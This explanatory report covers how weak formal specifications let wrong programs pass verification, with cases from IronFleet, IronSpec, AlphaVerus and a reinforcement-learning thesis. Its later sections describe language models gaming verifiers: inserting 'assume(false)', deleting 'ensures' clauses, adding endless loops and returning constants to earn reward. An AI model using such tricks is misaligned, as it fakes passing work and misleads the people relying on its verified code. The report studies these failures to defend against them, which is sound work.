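# Testing Formal Specifications by Searching for Wrong Programs That Satisfy Them

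## What it means for a wrong program to satisfy a specification

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written statement of what it must do, with a machine checking the proof. This statement, called a specification or contract, usually has two parts: a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. The tool that checks the proof is called a verifier. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both translate a program and its contract into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. Lean is a proof assistant, in which a person or a language model writes the proof and a small trusted core checks every step. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic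 library among the systems that engineers have verified.

A successful check covers every valid input, which testing can rarely do. But it compares the program only with the specification, not with the intention behind it, which is often stated in a sentence or two of English. If the specification omits an important requirement, a program that violates that requirement can still pass.

One way to find such omissions is to have an attacker try to write a plainly wrong program that the verifier still accepts. The attacker may be a person, a language model or a mutation tool (software that alters programs by fixed rules). If the attacker succeeds, the specification is weak, meaning that it accepts at least one program that the task rules out. The crudest examples are degenerate implementations, which are trivial programs that still satisfy the specification, such as one that always returns zero.

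### Sorting three numbers

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain the problem using the example of a program that should sort a list. Suppose the postcondition requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list then satisfies the contract, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

That postcondition allows many wrong outputs. For the input [3,1,2], there are 40 possible outputs if we include only lists of length at most 3 with values from 1 to 3. Twenty of them are in order, if repeats count as in order: the empty list, three lists of length one, six of length two and ten of length three. Only one of the twenty is the correct output.

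A second clause, requiring the output to be as long as the input, removes the empty list and nine others. The ten that remain run from [1,1,1] to [3,3,3]. A wrong program can still satisfy both clauses by returning a 1 for every element of the input, which is only slightly more complex than returning the empty list. A third clause, requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, leaves only [1,2,3].

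| Postcondition | Outputs admitted for [3,1,2] | Degenerate program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | anything that returns a list |
| sorted | 20 | return the empty list |
| sorted, equal length | 10 | return a 1 for every input element |
| sorted, equal length, same elements | 1 | none |

In Dafny the finished contract looks like this, with one `ensures` line for each clause of the postcondition:

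```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]  // sorted
  ensures |b| == |a|                                        // equal length
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)                        // same elements
```

A program that always returns [1,2,3] gives the right answer for [3,1,2], but it fails verification because the verifier covers all inputs and the program is wrong on [2,1]. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one passes. It is extremely slow, but the contract doesn't limit running time, so whether the slowness makes it wrong depends on the task.

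The word `multiset` in the last line matters because a multiset, unlike a set, records how often each element occurs. If the contract used sets instead, it would still allow only one output for [3,1,2], so testing that input alone would not reveal the problem. For [3,3,1], however, it would allow both [1,3,3] and [1,1,3]. A program could remove duplicates, sort the remaining elements, pad the front with copies of the smallest one, and still satisfy the contract.

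Narrowing the range of valid inputs makes a contract easier to satisfy, just as loosening the postcondition does. A precondition can therefore also let a wrong program satisfy the contract. With the line `requires |a| <= 1` added, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies all three clauses, because a list with at most one element is already sorted.

### The author, the attacker and the implementer

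The specification author turns a requirement into a contract, and the implementer writes the program that people will use, along with any proof the verifier needs. After the contract is written and before anyone trusts the implementer, an attacker tries to satisfy the contract with a wrong program. A successful attacker produces a witness, which is a program that verifies together with an input on which its output is wrong. For the first sorting contract, the empty-list program and the input [3,1,2] form a witness, from which the author can see which clauses are missing.

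The verifier confirms that the program meets the contract, but something else, called the oracle, has to determine whether the output is wrong. The oracle can be a set of test cases, a reference implementation (a program that the investigators take to be correct), a fuller specification or a person's judgement.

A single coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own, can write a program, its contract and its tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue against letting the builder of software also supply the evidence for it. Suppose a model reads "sort the list" as "sort the list and drop the duplicates". Its program drops duplicates, its contract permits that, and its tests expect it, so all three agree even though the program is wrong. A second agent helps only if it does not share the misreading, which it could pick up from the first agent's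 code or notes. Even agents that work separately may make related mistakes. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs developed by separate teams failed in correlated ways. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing verified security software in the language Ada/SPARK, ranks a mismatch between a specification and its published standard as the largest remaining risk. It proposes having independent agents work from the same standard to break shared assumptions.

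The two jobs also have opposing goals, which Agrawal (2026) calls the objective reversal in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*. An implementer treats a wrong program as a failure to repair, but an attacker is looking for one, and repairing it destroys the only evidence of what the contract fails to forbid. Sion and April likewise hold that whoever checks the software should demonstrate defects and leave the fixing to others, since a checker who makes repairs takes on a builder's incentives.

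An implementer who is rewarded for a successful verdict also has a reason to exploit a gap in the specification without reporting it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a process designed for such an agent, which might weaken a specification until it is trivial. A person reviews each specification for intent, and separate agents search it for counterexamples, which become cases that the finished program must reject. The files are then frozen. An implementing agent that finds a specification unworkable can report the conflict with evidence, but the environment refuses its edits. Philipp tested these safeguards with planted defects, found six leaks in the tools that enforce the process, and fixed them.

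The evidence on how separate the attacker needs to be is so far indirect. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the builder's own tests with those of a verifying agent. An agent that started from a fresh context detected more of the faults than the builder's tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though it occasionally flagged correct behaviour as wrong. Using a model from a different provider did not improve detection further. The experiment tested running code rather than attacking formal contracts, so it suggests only by analogy that a fresh context matters more for an attacker than a different model.

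### The set of admitted outputs

Silva and colleagues put the counting in the sorting example into exact form. Let P(x) be the precondition, true when x is a valid input, and let Q(x,y) be the postcondition, true when y is an acceptable output for x. The outputs that the specification admits for x are

A(x) = {y : Q(x,y)}.

A deterministic program f that always finishes satisfies the specification exactly when f(x) lies in A(x) for every valid x. The table above gives the size of A([3,1,2]) under each contract. A program can choose its output separately for each input, so the number of behaviours that pass is the product of the sizes of A(x) over all valid inputs. If the 40 short lists are also the possible inputs, the clause "sorted" allows 20 outputs for each, so 20⁴⁰ behaviours pass, or about 10⁵². Adding the equal-length clause reduces that to roughly 3 × 10³⁵, only one of which is sorting.

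Four classes of specification follow from the definition:

- A specification is underdetermined if A(x) has more than one member for some valid x.
- It is determinate if there is at least one valid x and A(x) has exactly one member for every such x.
- It is vacuous if no input is valid.
- It is infeasible if A(x) is empty for some valid x.

The first two sorting contracts are underdetermined and the last is determinate. A precondition requiring a list of negative length would make any of them vacuous, and every program would pass because there would be no input to check. A contract that requires the output to be sorted, to have the same elements as the input and to begin with the input's first element is infeasible at [3,1,2], because no output meets all three requirements.

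Silva and colleagues call underdetermined specifications "weak" and determinate ones "strong". This can be confusing because an underdetermined specification can be good. If the task is to sort words by length, for example, "of" and "to" may come in either order, so A(x) has two members and both are right. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which attacks specifications for fixes to real software, notes that a candidate program that verifies may just be a correct implementation written differently from the reference, so it exposes a weakness only if it fails the task. In *DafnyCert*, a certificate of weakness pairs a second verified program with an input where its output differs from the original's. This proves that the specification is underdetermined, but deciding whether the difference is also an error takes further judgement.

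A specification that allows only one output for each input can still be wrong. If we change the `<=` between `b[i]` and `b[j]` in the sorting contract to `>=`, the contract allows only [3,2,1] for the input [3,1,2]. Amster and colleagues give another example from a set of textbook programs with deliberate errors. The method `remove_front` should remove the first element of an array, but its contract requires the result to be everything except the last element. For [3,1,2], the correct output is [1,2], but the contract allows only [3,1]. This contract would pass a test for uniqueness, but an attacker can still break it with a program that removes the last element.

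A(x) has to match T(x), the set of outputs that the task allows. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, also model intention as a set of behaviours, and note that no tool can make the comparison automatically because only the user knows that set. A specification is weak if, for some input the task covers, it accepts an output outside T(x). It is over-restrictive if it rejects some output inside T(x), or if its precondition excludes an input that the task includes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, discuss a contract with both faults, for a method `Max`, which requires a non-empty array and a result at least as large as every element. The contract accepts the answer 100 for [3,1,4,1,5], and it excludes empty arrays, for which the code has a well-defined answer of −1.

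*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write Verus specifications, includes one specification that was too weak and another that was too strong. The weak one was for a task that required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. It checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted (3,6). The strong one put such an elaborate condition on the output that it rejected correct solutions. Searching for wrong programs can expose the first specification, but exposing the second requires a correct program that fails to verify.

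### Four ways to pass without doing the work

An attacker hopes to find a loose postcondition. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) includes a binary search in Dafny that has no postcondition. Dafny still proves that the program never reads outside the array, because it checks that by default, but the lines that return the answer could return anything and the program would still verify.

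Some postconditions are loose on purpose. Philipp's programs check certificates, which are the proofs that a solver supplies with its answers. Their contract requires that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true, so a checker that rejects every certificate satisfies it. Philipp accepts this because a wrongly rejected certificate reduces coverage but does not undermine trust, as a wrongly accepted one would. The evidence that the checkers are useful comes from running them, and two of them accept 15,662 proofs from one family of solvers. An earlier version also had an unwanted gap, because the proof did not yet cover the step that reported the verdict. Mutation testing (making small deliberate changes to the code) showed that a version with its exit calls swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

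Contradictory assumptions also let a verifier accept a false claim. Tomb and Joshi illustrate this with a function `Find`, whose contract specifies that it returns an index i, strictly between two bounds, at which a sequence holds a given value. `Find` has no body yet, and an annotation marks its contract as an axiom, which Dafny assumes without proof. A second method calls `Find` on the sequence [42, 43] to look for 47 between the bounds 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, but Dafny reasons about a call from the called function's contract, so it assumes that i does. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so Dafny proves that the sequence holds 45 at position i, although 45 occurs nowhere in it.

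In the terms of the previous section, `Find` is infeasible at this input. An implementer would have discovered the problem when trying to write the body, since no body could pass. Correcting the bounds would still leave the call infeasible, because 47 is not in the sequence and the precondition does not require it to be.

By default, Dafny does not warn when a proof rests on a contradiction. An older remedy, smoke testing, inserts the claim `assert false` at various points in a program. If the verifier can prove the claim, either the assumptions conflict or no execution reaches that line. Tomb and Joshi instead record which statements each proof relied on, and have Dafny warn when a proof did not use the goal it was meant to prove. On the one project where they could compare the two methods, smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings and their method produced 78. A contradiction can also come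 from outside the specification. In another project, 69 of their method's warnings came from an inconsistency in Dafny's own background axioms, which Dafny's developers have since fixed.

The third route is a loop that never ends. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a program C satisfies a precondition P and a postcondition Q if the output satisfies Q for every input that satisfies P *and on which C terminates*. Logicians call this partial correctness. A program that always loops forever never produces a wrong output, so it satisfies even the full three-clause sorting contract. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a study of training models to write Verus proofs, reports a case in which a model had to prove that a function returned the running maximum of a list of numbers. The model put an endless loop just before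 the return statement, and Verus accepted the result.

Total correctness adds the requirement that the program finish. Dafny enforces this for every program. Dafny's *Termination* explains that each loop and recursive call needs a measure that shrinks every time and cannot shrink forever. Verus is less strict with executable code. It now requires such a measure by default, but Verus' *Lightweight termination checking*, a page of the tool's guide, describes the check as a lint. The check assumes that everything a function calls also terminates, and a programmer can switch it off. An attacker can avoid the problem of nontermination by running the candidate on the witness input, since a program that never returns cannot produce a wrong output.

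Finally, verification languages have escape hatches, which are commands that let programmers skip a proof while their work is unfinished. In Dafny, `assume false` deliberately introduces a contradiction, and `{:verify false}` turns off checking for a method. Verus has `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`. These commands are not rare in serious code. Tomb and Joshi found 17 direct uses of `assume false` across four code bases, nine of them in Dafny's standard library.

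`assume false` works as in the `Find` example, except that the contradiction is in the program instead of the specification. A program that contains it will pass against any contract, including a perfect one, so its success is no evidence about the contract. An attack that counts such programs as hits measures only how carefully somebody configured the checker. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models supply missing proof hints, therefore does not count a solution that uses either of the Dafny commands or changes the specification. The second rule is needed too, because altering the specification was the most common form of cheating in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. One model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned the postconditions into preconditions and left nothing to prove. The remedy was to compare digital fingerprints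 of each function's specification from before and after the model's work, and to reject any proof where they differed.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers often describe faulty specifications as unsound or incomplete, but some use these words in the opposite sense from others. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits every input-output pair that the program can produce, and complete if it admits no other pairs. Under these definitions, a postcondition that is always true is sound but incomplete.

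Wang and colleagues use these terms the other way around, calling a specification complete if it accepts every correct input-output pair and sound if every pair it accepts is correct. Their example is a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. Its contract fixes the length of the result but does not require the result to come from the collection, so for the collection {[1,2], [3]} it permits [9]. Wang and colleagues call this contract complete but unsound, while Huang and colleagues would call a contract with the same omission sound but incomplete.

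Dai and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues, while Agrawal uses "completeness" in Huang and colleagues' sense. The papers also measure specifications against different standards. Huang and colleagues measure a specification against the program at hand, so one that exactly describes a buggy program counts as both sound and complete. Dai and colleagues measure it against what the user intended.

This report uses *weak* for a specification that accepts a program the task rules out, and *over-restrictive* for one that rejects a correct program or excludes a legitimate input, whatever terms the original papers use.

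## IronFleet and IronSpec: wrong programs accepted in verified systems

Experts who verify large systems also write weak specifications, and researchers were exposing them with deliberately wrong programs before language models were used for this. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three distributed systems, programs that run on several machines and coordinate over a network. Two, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of a service on several machines so that it keeps running if some fail. The third, Chapar, stores data under named keys on several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet's in Dafny and the others' in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

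The investigators read code and specifications, disturbed the network and the disk while the systems ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system, 3 in the verification tools and 2 in specifications. They looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that keep the machines in agreement and found none. A year of bug reports for four comparable unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered.

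### The IronFleet patch

A client that gets no reply from a replicated service cannot tell whether its request or the reply was lost, so it has to send the request again, perhaps to another server. The network may also duplicate packets. The servers can therefore receive the same request twice. Replication libraries usually number each client's requests and skip any they have already handled. Applications rely on the resulting guarantee, called exactly-once execution.

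IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the patched system still passed verification.

IronFleet includes a simple counter as an example application. Suppose the counter is at 5 and a client asks the service to add one. The servers raise it to 6, but the reply never arrives, so the client repeats the request. The original servers recognise the repeated request number and leave the counter at 6, but the patched servers add one again, so the counter ends up at 7 even though the client wanted only one increment.

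The proof still succeeds because the specification describes an imaginary single machine that executes requests one after another, and requires only that the real servers produce outputs this machine could produce. The specification doesn't limit how often the imaginary machine may execute the same request. That machine can also add one twice and go from 5 to 7, so the patched servers satisfy the specification.

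IronFleet places an abstract description of the protocol between the specification and the code. One part of the proof shows that the protocol meets the specification, and another shows that the code follows the protocol. To pass verification, a wrong program therefore needs matching changes in the code and the protocol. An attacker can change both, because users have to trust only the top-level specification.

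Fonseca and colleagues also confirmed the gap without using a wrong program. They combined IronFleet's specification with the counter's and proved in Dafny that a single counter operation could leave the counter in any state.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacked the guarantee but did not consider this a bug. They said that they had known about it, that an application could filter duplicates itself, and that linearizability (roughly, behaving like a single machine) as they understood it did not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues pointed out in their conference slides that the code and the specification could be made to match either by adding the guarantee to the specification and proving it, or by removing the filter from the code.

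MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* call a version without the filter "probably incorrect", meaning that users would not expect it. They add that proving a key-value store correct on top of this specification would be difficult. That difficulty seems the better reason to call the specification weak, because anyone who builds a verified application on IronFleet can rely only on what the specification guarantees, however well the current code behaves.

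### Searching for the patch automatically

After making the patch by hand, Fonseca and colleagues built a mutation tool to look for similar patches. It changes parts of conditions, blocks updates to data structures and comments out statements, choosing the change and its location at random. The user names the functions to alter and limits the number of changes in each. The tool took an average of 377, 18 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to produce a version that disabled the filter and still passed verification.

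The researchers knew what they were looking for when they ran this test, and they chose functions where a change could disable the filter. The test shows that random changes can reproduce a known attack, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers warn that an unguided search could take a lot of computation, because several changes have to match before the verifier accepts the result.

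### A check that could not fail

The study's other specification fault was in an example client for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". A second user reads the message and, if it says "Uploaded", fetches the photo. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who can see the message can also see the photo, so the client should end by checking that the photo is not empty. Instead, it checked that the message was not empty, which was already certain because the client had just confirmed that it said "Uploaded". A store that delivered the message without the photo would therefore have passed. The developers corrected the check. The study's testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but not this one.

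One of the tool faults was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verification. When the underlying prover crashed, NuBuild misread its output and reported success for any program, even one that asserted `false`. For anyone attacking a specification, a pass was then no evidence about it, as with `assume false`. Fonseca and colleagues recommend checking that the verifier rejects claims that must fail, in the environment where it will run, before trusting a pass.

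Neither specification fault had made a server return a wrong answer, because the servers' code did more than its specification required. A verified component fails only if the program has a bug that the specification or verifier misses. In January 2022, Notional Finance found such a bug, which allowed double spending, in a deployed, verified smart contract. The proof had passed because part of the specification was vacuous.

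### Three ways to test a specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites that case as a reason to test specifications systematically. It traces the idea to work by Kemmerer in 1985, but reports that developers of verified systems still relied on reading their specifications carefully. One of the team, Manos Kapritsos, had helped build IronFleet. IronSpec extends Dafny with two automatic tools and adds a method for writing small proofs by hand.

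The simplest tool, a sanity checker of about 300 lines, checks only which inputs and outputs a contract refers to. It raises a high-severity flag if the postconditions depend on none of the input or constrain none of the output. The flag is medium if they constrain only part of the output and low if they depend on only part of the input. A sorting contract that requires only a sorted result gets a high-severity flag because its postconditions don't refer to the input list. The checker needs no program or proof and does not run the verifier.

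A *spec-testing proof* resembles a unit test, but it tests the contract instead of the program. The tester picks a specific input and output and asks Dafny to prove that the contract accepts or rejects the pair. If `SortSpec` stands for the sorted-only postcondition, a tester might write:

```
lemma RejectsLostElement(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  requires a == [3, 1, 2] && b == [1, 2]
  ensures !SortSpec(a, b)
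{ }
```

Dafny can't prove this, either because the claim is false or because it is true but the proof needs more intermediate steps than Dafny can find. The tester therefore removes the exclamation mark and tries to prove the opposite claim. That proof succeeds, which shows that the contract accepts a "sorted" list with an element missing.

IronSpec's other automatic tool mutates the specification. It requires a program with a working proof and makes one small change to the contract at a time, without changing the program. Suppose a method returns the length of a list `a` as a natural number `n`, but its postcondition says only `n <= |a|`. IronSpec can replace `<=` with `==`, `>=`, `<`, `>` or `!=`. A program that returns the true length satisfies only the versions with `==` and `>=`. IronSpec reports just `n == |a|`, because it is stricter than `n >= |a|`.

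The developer can then look at the return values that the original contract accepts and the stricter one rejects. For [3,1,2], these are 0, 1 and 2, so a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the original contract.

For a postcondition, IronSpec first discards mutations that are equivalent to the original or weaker, because the existing program necessarily satisfies them. It also discards mutations that make the specification vacuous. It then reruns the full proof only for the mutations that remain, since this step usually takes the most computing time.

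Fonseca and colleagues had mutated the program instead of the specification. In the length example, the attacker would leave `n <= |a|` alone and replace the method's body with `n := 0`. If Dafny accepts the result, the attacker has a wrong program, and any non-empty list completes the witness. A surviving mutation of the specification indicates only that the real program does something the contract does not require, and a person still has to work out whether a program without that behaviour would be wrong.

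Goldweber and colleagues mutated specifications rather than programs because specifications are shorter and so have fewer possible mutations. The verifier could also compare two contracts to see which is stricter, which no general method can do for two programs. Mutating programs would have left them with more irrelevant survivors to examine by hand.

### From a flag to a one-byte ciphertext

The AWS Encryption SDK for Dafny is a verified library that other developers use as a reference for versions in other languages. Its `Encrypt` method returns a structure with several fields, but the postconditions constrained only some of them, so the sanity checker raised a medium-severity flag. The methods that `Encrypt` calls had postconditions too, but the library did not export them, so they did not constrain the remaining fields.

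To test whether the missing constraints mattered, the investigators wrote an `Encrypt` that ignores the message and returns a single zero byte as the ciphertext, and the proof passed. This program is clearly wrong even without a reference implementation to compare it to, because every message has the same ciphertext and a recipient could not tell which one the sender had encrypted. The contract for `Decrypt` had the same weakness and accepted a program that always returns a zero byte. In each case, it took less than an hour to get from the flag to a confirmed bug. The library's real code appeared correct.

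### Ten bugs in six systems

Goldweber and colleagues found bugs in all six of the open-source systems they tested, and the systems' developers confirmed the bugs. The table groups the ten bugs by the technique that gave the first hint of each one.

| First hint | Bugs | Systems | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity checker | 5 | TrueSat (a logic solver), 2; Eth2.0 (a specification for Ethereum), 1; AWS Encryption SDK, 2 | one flagged outright; under an hour for each of the others |
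| Spec-testing proofs | 3 | QBFT (a blockchain agreement protocol) | from a few hours to several days for a full set of proofs |
| Mutated specifications | 2 | an Ethereum validator protocol, 1; daisy-nfsd (a file server), 1 | tens of minutes to hours for each surviving mutation |

The contracts in daisy-nfsd allowed operations that always return an error. The investigation took one to two hours, much of it spent understanding the system, which the investigators had not built. Its developers already knew of the problem.

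The three QBFT bugs would have been hard to find only by looking for a wrong implementation, because they were in the model of the protocol's surroundings. QBFT is meant to keep a blockchain consistent even if some participants cheat, so its specification states what a cheating participant, called the adversary, can do. The model wrongly stopped the adversary from forwarding certain signatures it had received. It also let the adversary use honest participants' signatures it had never received. The third bug was in a function that supplies new blocks, whose contract was so loose that even an honest participant could propose a block that already carried enough signatures for approval.

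When the investigators removed the unjustified restriction on forwarding, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol violated its safety property. The original proof had passed because the faults offset one another. Restricting an adversary has much the same effect as narrowing a precondition.

### Cost and false alarms

Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 spec-testing proofs for five small example specifications with planted faults. Dafny proved 49 without help, and the other 21 needed an average of 1.7 extra lines of proof. The proofs exposed every planted fault.

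Mutation used more computing time. On a cluster of 21 servers, each daisy-nfsd contract took under five minutes, each part of the QBFT specification took 80 to 162 minutes, and the validator protocol took 191 minutes. Checking the QBFT proof once takes about an hour.

In QBFT, the validator protocol and daisy-nfsd, 25 mutations survived, and the investigators judged 13 of them to be false alarms because the weakness was intended. Across all the specifications they mutated, including the small examples, 61 mutations survived with no other false alarms, so the overall rate of about one in five overstates the method's precision on real software. Eleven of the false alarms further restricted the adversary in QBFT's model, and a proof that holds against a strong adversary also holds against a weaker one. These still prompted the investigators to ask whether the adversary was already too restricted.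 Three other surviving mutations pointed to parts of the QBFT network model that nothing else used.

The tool also missed a fault planted in a sorting specification. When the investigators paired this specification with a correct sorting program, none of the 50 mutations survived, because annotations inside the program made the proof fail under the changed contracts.

### What tools have since taken over

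Silva and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that weak specifications occur in real verified systems. Their tool mutates the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did. It then runs the surviving programs on generated inputs to find the differing outputs that its certificates of weakness need. Language models can now also do the more inventive work of writing a wrong program to suit a particular contract, which the IronSpec team did by hand for `Encrypt`.

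## AlphaVerus and reinforcement learning: models that exploit weak specifications

People set out to break the specifications of IronFleet and the AWS library, but a language model can end up exploiting a weak specification without anyone intending it. In a common kind of training, a model writes programs, a verifier checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. When a contract is weak, the wrong programs that pass are usually easier to write and prove than right ones.

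*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes one such loop. It generates new specifications, has a model try to write programs that satisfy them, and uses the verifier's results to improve the model.

### Translating Dafny into Verus

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) ran into this problem while trying to get a model to write verified Rust. At the time, fewer than ten public repositories used Verus, so the model had few examples to learn from. Dafny had more, so their system, AlphaVerus, translated programs from DafnyBench into Verus and used the successful translations as examples for later attempts. The weights of the model, Llama 3.1 70B, never changed, and it improved from round to round only because its prompts drew on a larger pool of examples.

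Each round has three stages. In the first, the model reads a Dafny program and writes 256 candidate translations, each with its own specification, code and proof. If Verus accepts none of them, the second stage tries to repair the candidates that are at least syntactically correct. The model revises them in response to the verifier's error messages, and the search concentrates on the versions with the highest scores:

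score = (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions

A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.63.

The third stage, called critique, is necessary because the model writes the specification as well as the program. A translation that drops a difficult postcondition is easier to prove. AlphaVerus therefore puts every verified translation through three checks:

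- A set of hand-written rules searches the text for escape hatches such as `assume(false)` and for trivial preconditions.
- A comparison model reads the Dafny and Verus versions and judges whether their contracts match. It answers 32 times, and AlphaVerus rejects the translation if enough of the answers object.
- An exploit model tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program.

The comparison model has to allow some differences, because Verus requires a proof that numbers will not overflow, while Dafny's integers have no upper limit. Under its instructions, a Fibonacci function can reasonably be restricted to inputs up to 47, but not to inputs up to 5.

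### The exploit model

The exploit model receives the candidate's specification without the program and writes 32 attempts at a trivial solution. Its instructions describe such a solution as usually one to five lines long and usually returning a constant. Verus checks each attempt, and if any passes, AlphaVerus discards the translation. AlphaVerus also saves the specification and the program that satisfied it as an example for the exploit model in the next round, so the exploit model, like the translator, accumulates examples over time.

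One example in the exploit model's prompt is a function that should compute 2 to the power n. Its postcondition is `result == result`, which is true of any value, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies the contract, even for n = 3, where the right answer is 8. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe subtler gaps, such as an array task whose specification doesn't fix the length of the result, so an empty array passes.

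AlphaVerus rejects a translation as soon as the exploit model finds a simple program that verifies. It does not run that program or compare its output with the Dafny original, so it has no oracle to tell whether the program is wrong. Some tasks have short correct answers. A function that returns the larger of two numbers needs only one line, and that line satisfies even a perfect contract. AlphaVerus may therefore discard some good translations. This is tolerable when the aim is to collect clean examples, but a successful exploit is not a witness until a further check shows that the program is wrong.

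AlphaVerus translated about 45% of the 562 DafnyBench programs it attempted. The final collection contained 247 translated programs, 102 records of successful repairs and 579 exploit pairs. Exploit pairs can outnumber translations because each Dafny program has many candidate translations. An exploit pair is a specification and a simple program that passed together, so 579 is not a count of specifications confirmed to be weak.

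With these examples in its prompt and the same repair search, Llama solved 32.9% of 85 verified programming tasks, up from 11.8%. GPT-4o solved 27.1%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### What happened without the critics

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 DafnyBench programs without the critique stage. At first, only one translation contained `assume(false)`. Verus accepted that translation, so it became an example for the next round, and soon the model was using `assume(false)` in every program. The number of accepted translations rose quickly, while the number of correct ones levelled off.

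Even after that statement was blocked, the model wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in others, and used a rare debugging option that permits infinite loops.

This experiment shows that the critique stage as a whole was necessary, but not how much the exploit model contributed, because all three checks were missing at once. A text search is enough to catch `assume(false)`, so the exploit model should matter more for the trivial specifications, which can take many forms.

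One of the published translations contains an error that the exploit model was unlikely to catch. The original Dafny program computes a sequence that starts at 0. At step k, it subtracts k if the current value is greater than k, and otherwise adds k. The first five values are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 2. The Verus contract instead requires the result to be n(n+1)/2, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10.

Like the `remove_front` contract, this one is determinate but wrong, and no constant can satisfy it. The translated program shows the error because it verifies but returns 10 for the input 4, where the Dafny program returns 2. The comparison model accepted the translation even though it was given both contracts. Running the two programs on the first five inputs would have exposed the error.

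### A reinforcement-learning run that rewarded constants

In AlphaVerus, the model could weaken the specifications because it wrote them. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), fixed the specifications in advance, but the model still exploited them.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 tasks and held back another 265 for evaluation. The tasks came from a collection of programming problems that other researchers had translated into Dafny. Each had an English description, a contract and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A separate check gave no reward to programs that changed the contract or used a construct that bypasses verification, such as `assume false`.

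The training method compares eight attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to produce attempts with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative scores.

Suppose a program can satisfy a contract by returning 0. Seven of a model's eight programs are attempts at the real algorithm. They compile, but their proofs fail, so each earns 0.1. The eighth returns 0 and earns 1. The average reward is about 0.21, which gives the eighth program a score of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training on this group therefore encourages returning 0 and discourages attempts to solve the problem.

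The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. Allowing for partial credit, this means between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. To find out why the reward rose, Tan examined the outputs logged throughout training for five held-out tasks. The programs had become short, and they barely changed from one checkpoint to the next.

One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, appears to be a programming-contest problem about finding the smallest box size that lets k boxes hold n cowbells, with at most two in each box. The contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. With one box and cowbells of sizes 2 and 5, the box must have size 7, so 0 is wrong and this input completes a witness.

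A second task, Farm-area, was to compute the area of a farm that remains usable. Its specification included a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes ab − a − b + 1 from the farm's dimensions a and b, and the postcondition required the result to equal the function's value. The model's program just called the function.

Tan groups this case with the first as "specification hacking", but the two have different consequences. For a farm of 5 by 7, the second program returns 24, as the contract requires. If the formula is right, so is the program, and an attacker looking for wrong programs would find nothing. The fault is that the task gives away its answer, so the model learns very little from solving it.

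Tan lists three patterns, without counts:

| Pattern | What the model did | Does it expose a weak specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | returned a constant, or did nothing | yes, if the output is wrong |
| Specification leakage | called a function that computes the answer, or used a condition that encodes it | no |
| Optimising for the build | wrote programs that compile but do not verify, for the partial reward | no, because the verifier rejects them |

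Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that these patterns occurred, but not to estimate how much of the reward came from wrong programs.

### Removing the weak tasks

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 on three scales: how faithfully the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution the contract revealed, and how difficult the task was. Filtering left 1,149 tasks. The source used for the first run lost the most, keeping only 196 of its 677 tasks. The other 481 did not necessarily have weak specifications, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy or revealed too much.

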